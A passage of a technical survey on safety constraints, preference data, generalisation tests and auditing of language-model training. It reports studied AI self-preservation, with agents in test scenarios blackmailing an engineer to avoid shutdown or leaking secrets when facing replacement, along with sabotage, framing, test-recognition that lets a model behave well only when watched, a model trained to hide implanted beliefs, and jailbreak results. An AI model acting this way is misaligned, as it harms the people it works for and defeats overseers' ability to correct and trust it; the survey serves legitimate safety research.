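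The researchers tested their model on 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as something innocent. It answered 106 safely and the Safe RLHF model answered 22, but those ratings came from the researchers' own cost model. The difference was smaller when people compared the two models' replies to 1,172 prompts. They judged the new model's reply less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. The researchers had changed the cost model as well as the penalty, so it isn't clear how much the penalty contributed.

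### How comparisons distort costs

Pandit and colleagues replaced the Safe RLHF cost model because they thought it reacted to alarming words. One test reply told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model scored the reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe. Their replacement, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, scored it 0.05.

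They blame the comparisons. When a labeller compares two safe replies, they must mark one as more harmful, and the loss pushes that reply's cost up. Six replies give 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can push a safe reply's cost above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison comes with the labels of both replies. If a safe reply has a cost of zero and the other reply is safer still, the comparison pushes the first reply's cost up with a gradient of less than 0.5, while its label pushes it down with a gradient of 0.5. The argument therefore works only if training counts each label once. The lock-picking score seems more likely to come from a cost model that has learned to associate certain words with harm.

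In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) worry about the opposite error, underestimating severe harm. They study control tasks such as robot navigation, where nobody can fully specify the constraint and a program has to learn it from people's comparisons of whole runs. One collision often leads to others, so a few runs are far worse than the rest.

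The usual preference formula captures the size of large differences in harm badly because it saturates. If one run scores 5 higher on harm than another, the formula already predicts that people will prefer the less harmful run 99.3% of the time, so a difference of 100 would look almost the same in the data. Suppose nine runs in ten have a true harm score of 0 and the tenth has a score of 100, but the learned model gives the tenth a 5. The model ranks the runs perfectly, yet its average is 0.5 and the true average is 10. With a limit of 1 on average harm, training would treat a dangerous robot as safe.

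Their remedy requires unsafe runs to score above some positive number $\delta$ instead of just above zero. With $\delta = 2$, an unsafe run that currently scores 1 is pushed up 2.7 times as hard. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail, but not that the tail is the right size, which depends on $\delta$. They also reward the cost model for spreading out its scores, because the robot learns little from nearly equal costs. To reduce labelling, they first train the cost model on existing comparisons and collect new ones only while the robot is learning. In their benchmarks, the method did better than earlier ones on both safety and reward. These results don't show whether harm from chatbots has such a heavy tail, though one reply that gives a lethal dose would surely outweigh many that leave out a caution.

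Latham and Moharrami note that comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so an absolute limit needs a zero point from somewhere else. Safe RLHF takes it from the safety labels. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring an improvement over the reference model, so that any constant added to the scores cancels out. But if the reference model is very harmful, a model that improves on it by a fixed amount may still be harmful.

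### What the limit guarantees

Even when the multiplier is exactly right, the limit holds only for the learned cost, on average, over the training prompts.

Suppose the cost model fails to flag one in five of the dose model's answers that lack a caution. Training stops when the measured rate of such answers is 10%, with $\lambda$ at only 0.58, but the true rate is 14.5%. When a keyword search had the same blind spot, training with a limit and no comparisons led to a true rate of 20.6%. The comparisons help because the reward model still gives lower scores to answers that the cost model misses. This protection would be weaker if both models had learned the same blind spot from the same labellers.

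The average can also hide individual harms, since very safe replies can offset unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues describe a 2026 method called RAD that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. They also describe a method that replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. Both methods still depend on the learned cost.

Latham and Moharrami say that their guarantee does not cover individual prompts and replies or a change in the kind of prompt. In their test, a program chose between two existing replies to each prompt, maximizing safety subject to a minimum average helpfulness. The average shortfall in helpfulness dropped from 0.239 to 0.0006 on the training prompts and to zero on the test prompts, but the test prompts came from the same dataset and the shortfall was measured with the learned scores. Changing the prompts made a large difference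 with Safe RLHF, where training left few harmful replies to the original evaluation prompts but many to the jailbreak prompts. Crowdworkers judged the first set and a cost model was used to score the second, but that is unlikely to explain most of so large a gap.

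## Testing whether behaviour carries over to new situations

Models trained with Safe RLHF gave few harmful replies to ordinary prompts but many to jailbreak prompts, so success on one kind of prompt is weak evidence of success on another. Before testing a model, the developer has to decide how the test should differ from training.

### What to hold out

The easiest test of the dose model asks new questions about the medicines that appeared in training. Harder tests change more:

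| What is new | Example for the dose model |
|---|---|
| Wording | A nurse's shorthand instead of a full question |
| Numbers in a rule | "Keep the caution under 20 words", after training on limits of 30 to 50 |
| Topic | Medicines that no training question mentioned |
| Type of rule | A rule about citing sources, after training on rules about cautions |
| Setting | An agent that uses software to fill in a prescription form |

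Behaviour may not carry over even to new wordings of the same request. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test models on "cousin prompts", which make almost the same request with different phrasing or framing. They warn that near-perfect scores on a standard test don't necessarily mean a model is reliable in use. A model that follows a rule for 90% of wordings would follow it for ten in a row only about 35% of the time, assuming its successes are independent.

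A test also needs many different situations. Suppose the dose model always adds a caution for 90% of medicines and never for the rest. A test on 20 randomly chosen medicines would miss the problem 12% of the time, even with a thousand replies about each one. With 50 medicines, it would miss the problem only 0.5% of the time.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a general version of this. Part of the error in measuring a model shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, however many replies the developer samples for each. If the compute needed depends only on the total number of replies, the paper's bound on this error implies that one reply per prompt is best. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as writing a reply, four replies per prompt is best.

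The developer should also repeat the whole training run with several random seeds, as in the reanalysis of the sentiment rule. Some tests should stay unlike anything in training, because once training examples resemble a test, a high score on it is no longer evidence that the behaviour carries over.

### Rules that a program can check

IFEval, a popular test of whether language models follow instructions exactly, uses only 25 types of rule, such as a maximum number of sentences or a required keyword. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80%, and some developers were generating training data from the same rule types. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that models had learned these particular rules rather than how to follow rules in general.

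Pyatkin and colleagues built a test called IFBench by writing 58 new types of rule, such as keeping a ratio of two statements to every question, and attaching them to 300 unpublished prompts from real conversations. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit the older rules. Part of the gap between scores on the older and new rules must also come from difficulty, because they chose challenging rules for the test.

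In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) report better results on unfamiliar rules. They built about 22,000 training instructions with an average of 6.2 rules each, covering length, keywords, format, content and style. Programs checked the length, keyword and format rules, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged the content and style rules. Reinforcement learning on these instructions raised the IFEval score of Tulu 3 SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 68.4% to 84.5%.

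Scores rose in most IFEval categories, including some missing from the training data. The exceptions were rules about how a reply starts or ends, and rules about which language to use, where the model already scored 100%. Training used only English instructions without follow-up questions, yet the score on the third turn of multilingual conversations rose from 40.3% to 54.0%.

The two studies mean different things by unseen rules. Peng and colleagues tested on IFEval's categories, while Pyatkin and colleagues tested on rules that IFEval doesn't contain. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, make it possible to compare them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the VerIF data and tested it on both IFEval and IFBench, and Pyatkin and colleagues had trained the same model on their own data:

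| Training data | IFEval before and after | IFBench before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pyatkin and colleagues' rules | 74.7% → 89.1% | 31.3% → 45.9% |
| VerIF, all rules | 72.5% → 78.4% | 28.9% → 29.6% |
| VerIF, only rules checked by programs | 72.5% → 80.8% | 28.9% → 31.6% |

Training on the VerIF data clearly improved scores on IFEval. The gains on IFBench were 0.7 and 2.7 points, which could be chance in a test of 300 prompts. VerIF's positive result and IFBench's negative one are therefore compatible, because IFEval's rules were closer to the VerIF training data.

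Pyatkin and colleagues raised a model's IFBench score by 14.6 points without training it on any of the benchmark's rules. They trained it on the rules from IFEval plus 29 new ones, designed to teach skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying text. IFBench tests the same skills with different rules, so the model probably learned skills it could use under new rules, a narrower ability than being able to follow any rule. The training runs differed in other ways too, so the 29 rules may not explain the whole gain.

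### Holding out numbers and categories

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested smaller changes. In one experiment, the training rules set a maximum of between 20 and 40 sentences, while the test rules set a maximum of between 1 and 20. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better. A developer who expects limits of 10 to 50 words on cautions should therefore train on at least that range.

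IFEval scores fell the most when training left out all length rules or all keyword rules, and hardly changed when it left out all rules about capital letters or all rules about format. Holding out a single category of rules could therefore give a misleading impression of how well training carries over.

Testing only on familiar rules can also exaggerate the difference between training methods. Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and checking programs for both. When training started from a model that had already been through preference training, reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7%. On IFBench, which tests new rules, the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, so the gap shrank from 10 points to 1.3.

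### Rules that need a judge

A caution about medicines is harder to check than a word count. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) reports that training with checkable rewards brought compliance with format, length and punctuation rules close to perfect, but helped much less with rules that depend on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language.

Training with a language model as judge can cover more rules, but the judge makes mistakes. Zeng and colleagues compared judges' decisions with those of human experts. Qwen3-32B caught only 21% of the replies that broke an instruction's content and style rules when it judged all the rules at once, and 55% when it judged each rule separately. Programs caught 81% of the replies that broke rules they could check.

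This affected training. Models that practised only on judged rules earned rewards about 4% higher than models that practised only on program-checked rules, but scored about 2% lower in tests. Training on program-checked rules led to a higher average test score for all four starting models, even though two of the five tests included rules about meaning and style. This fits the earlier finding that graders' errors can grow during training with rule-based rewards.

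Zeng and colleagues conclude that accurate rewards matter more than varied rules, but their results support a weaker claim. Training on both kinds of rule gave a higher average than training on program-checked rules alone for two of the four models, and a lower average for the other two.

Peng and colleagues found a clear benefit from the judge. When they stopped scoring the judged rules, their model's IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 74.7%, and its score on a test with a wider mix of rules fell from 72% to 59%. They used a different judge and starting model from Zeng and colleagues. They also seem to have left the unscored rules in the prompts, which could have taught the model to ignore them. Zeng and colleagues trained on instructions that contained only checkable rules.

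Training a model to follow new rules can also make it worse at the task itself. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt asked what price would maximize a flower shop's profit and required certain keywords in the answer. The trained model kept repeating the keywords and never solved the problem. On AlpacaEval, a general test of chat quality, their Tulu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

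Adding a learned reward model to the rule checks brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score was then 30%, compared with 44.6% for training on the checks alone. A developer would need to test both rule-following and quality to see this trade-off.

### Reward models on new kinds of question

A reward model's errors can also grow when the questions change. Tang and colleagues give a bound on this. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of questions and replies in the preference data, $D_{\text{new}}$ the distribution when people use the trained model, and $\epsilon$ the reward model's root-mean-square error on the preference data. With scores between 0 and 1, the error in the trained model's average score is at most

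$$C\,\epsilon, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\left[\left(\frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}$$

The coefficient $C$ is 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows when the model receives questions or gives replies that were rare in the preference data. Tang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the product of one coefficient for the change in questions and another for the change in replies.

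Suppose 1% of the labellers' questions were about rare medicines, but 20% of users' questions are. The coefficient for the questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{0.99} + \frac{0.2^2}{0.01}} \approx 2.16$$

For the replies, training the dose model on people's comparisons with $\beta = 1$ gives a coefficient of 1.15. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5. If the reward model has a typical error of 0.1 on the labellers' questions, the trained model's average score could be wrong by up to 0.25, though the actual error could be much smaller.

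If the preference data contain no questions about rare medicines, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however many comparisons about common medicines are added. Tang and colleagues recommend collecting preference data closer to what the trained model will encounter and produce. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) also assume a coverage condition, and they prove a bound for a simple linear reward model that halves when the amount of data quadruples.

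The bound also applies to written rules if the grader scoring the replies makes errors. A program that computes the intended score exactly makes no such errors. But an accurate score only measures how well the model does on new questions and doesn't ensure that it does well.

### From chat to agents with tools

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios where they worked as agents for a company, the models sometimes used their tools to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary RLHF data from chats and included no examples of agents using tools. That training had been good enough for models used mainly for chat.

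To remedy this, Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios for training and prompted a language model to remove examples in which the agent took the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 examples that passed this filter reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

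The researchers also chose examples with the preference model, the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training, but this worked even less well. They think the preference model, like Claude, was a poor judge of how an agent should behave in these scenarios. Written criteria have a practical advantage here, because changing a judge's instructions is easier than collecting new comparisons. However, the judge had instructions to look for exactly the behaviour in the test, and the experiment used both methods to select examples, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

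Adding reasons made a much larger difference. The researchers generated the examples with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty, then removed those instructions before training. The resulting replies more often explained why the agent should refuse. Training on the best set reduced the misaligned rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

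These low rates did not show that the model had become safer in general. Training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

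A different dataset did better on the audits. In it, people asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave considered answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The model never had to act as an agent. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the misaligned rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misaligned rate was 19%.

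Kutasov and colleagues also made small changes to reinforcement learning. They added tool descriptions to chat prompts that contained harmful requests, and made the background instructions more varied. Performance on the agent tests improved faster, even though the tools were never needed.

These results are mainly evidence about which situations the training data cover. Rule-based rewards that scored only chat replies could have left the same gap. The researchers warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios, and that they don't fully understand why some methods worked.

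### Bare rules, more rules and reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether explanations help. After pretraining, they trained the model on synthetic documents that discussed its specification, a stage called midtraining. They then fine-tuned it on conversations in which an assistant followed that specification.

The first test used preferences about cheese. One copy of Llama 3.1-8B was trained on documents that attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer affordable options in art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

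The conversations fit both values, just as the training examples that lead to a reasoning shortcut fit more than one interpretation of the concepts. The documents determined which value the model applied in new situations.

The more serious test involved an agent that handled a company's email and discovered that it might be replaced. It could respond by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no tools and no situations where the model learned it might be replaced. Midtraining and fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four random seeds. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning about the specification, lowered the rate only to 48% and 14%.

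The advantage of midtraining may not last with more fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data to as many as 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B reached a misaligned rate near zero with or without midtraining, as long as the examples included reasoning. They ran this comparison with only one seed, and the test had become too easy to show a difference between the methods.

They also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another divided them into many more specific subrules, and another explained the reasons for them. The two longer specifications had the same length, and training used the same amount of text for all three. Both subrules and reasons reduced misaligned behaviour. The researchers also measured how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

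| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons prevented this kind of misuse better than subrules did, but adding more detailed rules can still help when a developer finds a gap in a specification. The comparison covered only rules for how a model should respond to threats to itself or its goals, so reasons may help less with a simple requirement such as adding a caution about doses.

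### When documents alone don't help

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports much weaker effects from documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, and another on the same number about systems that behaved badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning by reinforcement learning, without safety training.

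On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, and the one that had read about good behaviour scored highest. In chat tests, the two copies that had read documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy that had read none. In agent tests, all three had similar average scores. In one chat test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy that had read about bad behaviour scored higher than the one that had read about good behaviour.

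This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who found that midtraining and fine-tuning together worked far better than either alone. OpenAI gave its model no fine-tuning on good behaviour, and its documents were stories about AI systems in general rather than explanations of the model's own specification. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefits of documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, but that training was itself meant to prevent harmful behaviour. The study of the o4-mini-sized model suggests that training on documents about good behaviour may have little effect once a model is trained heavily on other things.

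The researchers also warn that documents about AI safety could make a model better at recognizing tests. The model might then behave well only when it recognizes one, so a test that looks artificial would make it seem better behaved than it is.

Both companies have nevertheless moved towards explaining their principles. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of standalone principles with reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organized its guidance around five values and dropped much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and said it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

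The studies of explained rules are only indirect evidence on the choice between constraints and human feedback, because they train models on documents and demonstrations, and none compares a penalty in the training objective with a reward learned from preferences. They do suggest that how well a rule carries over can depend on the material used to teach it. Neither a penalty for missing cautions nor a record of which reply somebody preferred gives the model a reason for the caution.

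### Written criteria against learned rewards

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. The researchers had a 72-billion-parameter model write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions. The same model, helped by programs where possible, then scored two replies to each instruction against the checklist. The researchers used the pairs with the clearest differences as preference data to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. For comparison, they used existing reward models to choose the better replies, keeping the instructions, starting model and training method the same.

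The table shows the results on five tests. The first three measure how well a model meets explicit requirements, and the last two measure general chat quality:

| Source of the scores | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
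| Same 72B judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists gave the best results on all three tests of explicit requirements, though they barely improved on the starting model on the strict version of IFEval shown here. The Skywork reward model was better for general chat. On every test, the large judge did worse without a checklist, so the written criteria added something beyond the judge's ability. All five tests used new instructions, but none involved a change as large as moving from chat to agents with tools.

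The methods did not require equal resources. Scoring the replies took 92 hours on a machine with eight processors, while the DPO training took about three hours. Taking 5 judge scores per item instead of 25 cut the scoring time to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent. The reward models were already available, so the comparison leaves out the resources needed to collect their preference data and train them.

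*Auto-Rubric* (2025) compares how well written criteria and a reward model judge replies. A Qwen3-8B judge using criteria extracted from preference data picked the better reply in 80.9% of cases on one test and 88.3% on another, while a reward model of the same size scored 78.2% and 82.6%. The criteria came from general conversations but also worked in specialized subjects. However, better judging doesn't guarantee better training. In the checklist study, the two reward models predicted people's preferences better than checklists did, but the models trained with them were worse at meeting explicit requirements.

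Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, tested whether safety constraints carried over to a changed environment. Their program learned the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, then had to navigate a text-based environment in which the dangerous areas moved. They report fewer violations after the change than with standard RLHF. This was a small proof of concept, and it didn't test rules written by people.

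None of these comparisons gave both methods the same budget. A fair experiment would have to count the hours people spend writing rules and judging replies, as well as computing time. It would also have to test on topics, rule types and settings that neither the rule writers nor the labellers had covered.

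## Auditing written constraints and preference data

An auditor checking whether the dose model keeps to its 10% limit can examine what the developer asked for, what the training signal rewards, and what the trained model does. These three can differ. In the earlier keyword search example, the developer asked for 10% and the search measured exactly 10%, but 20.6% of replies were answers without a caution. An auditor who read only the rule and the training records would have found nothing wrong.

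| Subject of the audit | With a written constraint | With preference data |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer asked for | The rule, its definitions and its limit | The labellers' instructions, and the standards behind their choices |
| What the training signal rewards | The feature or grader, and the multiplier | The reward model |
| What the trained model does | Sampled replies, compared with the limit | Sampled replies, compared with a standard that the auditor has to supply |

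A written constraint makes the request easy to audit, but it doesn't settle how the model behaves.

### Inspecting a constraint

For the dose model, the auditor needs the definition of a caution, the 10% figure and the set of questions that training averages over. The auditor should then inspect the program or grader that applies the definition. People should check a sample of its decisions from late in training, including replies it passed, because a grader's errors can grow as training goes on.

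The multiplier shows how much the limit influenced training. Chittepu and colleagues interpret it as a penalty for harm. When the developer combined the limit with people's comparisons, the multiplier was 0.85. With a penalty of roughly that size, tightening the limit from 10% to 9% would lower the best achievable value of the training objective by about 0.009. If the multiplier were zero, the model would have met the limit anyway, and the auditor shouldn't attribute the result to the constraint.

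A low multiplier can also result from a bad detector. With a cost model that missed one in five of the answers that lacked a caution, the multiplier was only 0.58. An auditor who saw only that number might conclude that the limit had been easy to meet. Chittepu and colleagues add that a multiplier calculated on one set of prompts may be wrong for the prompts that users send.

The auditor should also ask for violation rates by medicine, language and type of user.

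### Finding contradictions in a specification

A specification can contain dozens of principles, and conflicts between them are hard to spot by reading. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these conflicts by comparing how models behave. They reasoned that models trained on the same document should act alike where its guidance is clear and differ where it is contradictory or vague.

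The researchers began with 3,307 values that earlier research at Anthropic had found Claude models expressing in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A language model then rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ratings. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

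Researchers tested whether disagreement between models pointed to faults in a document by checking replies from five OpenAI models against the version of OpenAI's Model Spec then in force. Three models from different companies judged the replies by majority vote. All five OpenAI models failed on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When several different approaches all fail, there may be no reply that satisfies the document. For example, one principle tells models to assume that users mean well, while others restrict dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, a model breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses.

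The judges' disagreements exposed vague wording. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of replies, and their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans, and the model gave a simplified example for educational purposes. Claude 4 Sonnet passed the reply, but OpenAI's o3 failed it because it didn't include a disclaimer that the model was not a licensed financial professional. Two auditors of the dose model could similarly disagree about a missing caution.

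The specification also didn't address some differences in quality. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges rated all the replies compliant, so their ratings didn't distinguish useful refusals from bare ones.

The failure rates depend heavily on how strict the judging is. If an objection from any one judge counts as a failure, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Requests that divide models are probably also harder, so some of the shared failures may come from the models' mistakes rather than from flaws in the document. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the values came from Claude's conversations, that they relied mainly on Claude models to measure disagreement, and that differences in pretraining could also make models diverge.

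Searching for disagreement between models also misses conflicts that every model resolves the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification required them to present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. The compliance check caught this case.

### Recovering principles from comparisons

Labellers' instructions are only a partial guide to preference data, because people fill the gaps with habits of their own, as the labellers who favoured an American hotline did. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover the standards that people actually applied. Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce judgements, and their method works backwards from the judgements to the principles:

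1. A language model looks at one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the comparisons, and the program counts how often the result matches the recorded choice.
5. The program discards principles that predict badly or rarely apply, and returns the best of the rest.

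The researchers then gave the principles to a language model and measured how many of the original choices it could reproduce. This test is uninformative on ordinary human preferences, because GPT-4o agrees with most of the choices without the principles. They therefore reversed every label in a set of 648 comparisons, extracted principles from half of them and tested those principles on the other half. GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels without the principles and 61% with them, so the principles captured part of the pattern in the labels but left 39% of the choices unexplained.

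They also used the method to look for biases. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two chatbots' replies, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" response matched 57.1% of the votes to which it applied. In another dataset, AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists matched 73.4% of the choices to which it applied, but it applied to only 12.2% of the pairs.

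In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find the features statistically, then ask a language model to name them from examples. They convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one reply's list from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about four of 32 recurring features. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, allowing for length.

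Because the features come from the replies alone, a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying for labels. For example, if both replies in every pair about medicines contained a caution, no number of comparisons would show whether labellers valued cautions.

The method found conflicting standards across seven datasets. In votes from the Arena site, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the requests were harmful, and voters chose the reply that complied. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who combined the two datasets would train on opposite preferences.

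This kind of audit can also identify which comparisons to fix. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other questions. That is better than the 25% expected from guessing, but still poor.

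The readable features predict people's choices less well than a reward model does. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including the Arena voters' dislike of refusals, which the older method had missed. They left out questions with objectively correct answers because the numbers that represent a reply's meaning are unlikely to capture whether it is correct. An audit of this kind might therefore show that labellers liked cautions, but it probably wouldn't show whether they preferred replies that gave the correct dose.

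Neither method proves why people chose as they did. Findeis and colleagues point out that several sets of principles may fit the same data equally well. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Sustainability was probably irrelevant to the questions, so an auditor would be mistaken to read the figure as hostility to environmentalism. But a reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalize the subject even where it was relevant.

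There is some evidence that the features reflect people's reasons. Some labellers in the same dataset explained their choices in writing. At least one of the roughly four features active in a comparison matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random.

### Examining the reward model

An auditor who knows what the labellers preferred still doesn't know what the reward model learned from them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top and "pathologist" near the bottom, alongside "killers" and "massacres".

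The rankings differed sharply, even between models from the same developer, so an audit of one reward model can't replace an audit of another. The reward models also gave systematically low scores to some references to groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people". Christian and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training the models to penalize harmful text. Movva and colleagues question how far findings from one-word answers apply to ordinary replies.

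Other methods work with full replies. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and filters them using altered versions of the replies. From 50 pairs of replies, it identified six suspected biases in one reward model, including higher scores for padding, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training on data built around such biases made three reward models more resistant to them and largely preserved their general accuracy.

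A reward model can also look better than it is if the test itself has superficial features that predict the correct choice. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for such features in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Among the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the preferred reply with 100% precision. A reward model that had only learned to favour apologies could therefore do well on some of those questions.

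DPO has no separate reward model to examine, but an auditor with both the trained model and the reference model can still calculate the score that training gave any reply, from the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses a related comparison of output scores to find out what fine-tuning changed. It tested the method on a model that researchers had given 52 false beliefs about reward models, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and had then trained to hide those beliefs. The tokens whose scores differed most pointed to several of the beliefs and to their common subject. Results like this suggest behaviours for the auditor to test.

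### Counting violations

Sampling replies works the same way whether the developer trained the model with a constraint or with preference data. Suppose an auditor draws $n$ questions at random from those that users ask, collects one reply to each, and finds that a share $\hat p$ of the replies are answers without a caution. The true rate could be higher than $\hat p$ by chance. An approximate upper bound is

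$$\hat p + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If the auditor repeated the whole procedure many times, the upper bound would be at or above the true violation rate about 95% of the time. With 8% violations among 300 replies, the bound is about 10.6%, so the sample doesn't support the claim that the model meets the 10% limit. With the same rate among 1,000 replies, the bound falls to about 9.4%, which supports the claim. At an 8% rate, the auditor would need a sample of at least about 500 replies to support it.

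The formula assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for samples of this size. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that doesn't make that assumption, would require about 3,700 replies.

The questions also need to be independent. If the auditor asked 50 questions 20 times each, and the model always treated the same question the same way, the 1,000 replies would contain only as much information as 50. The bound would then be about 14%.

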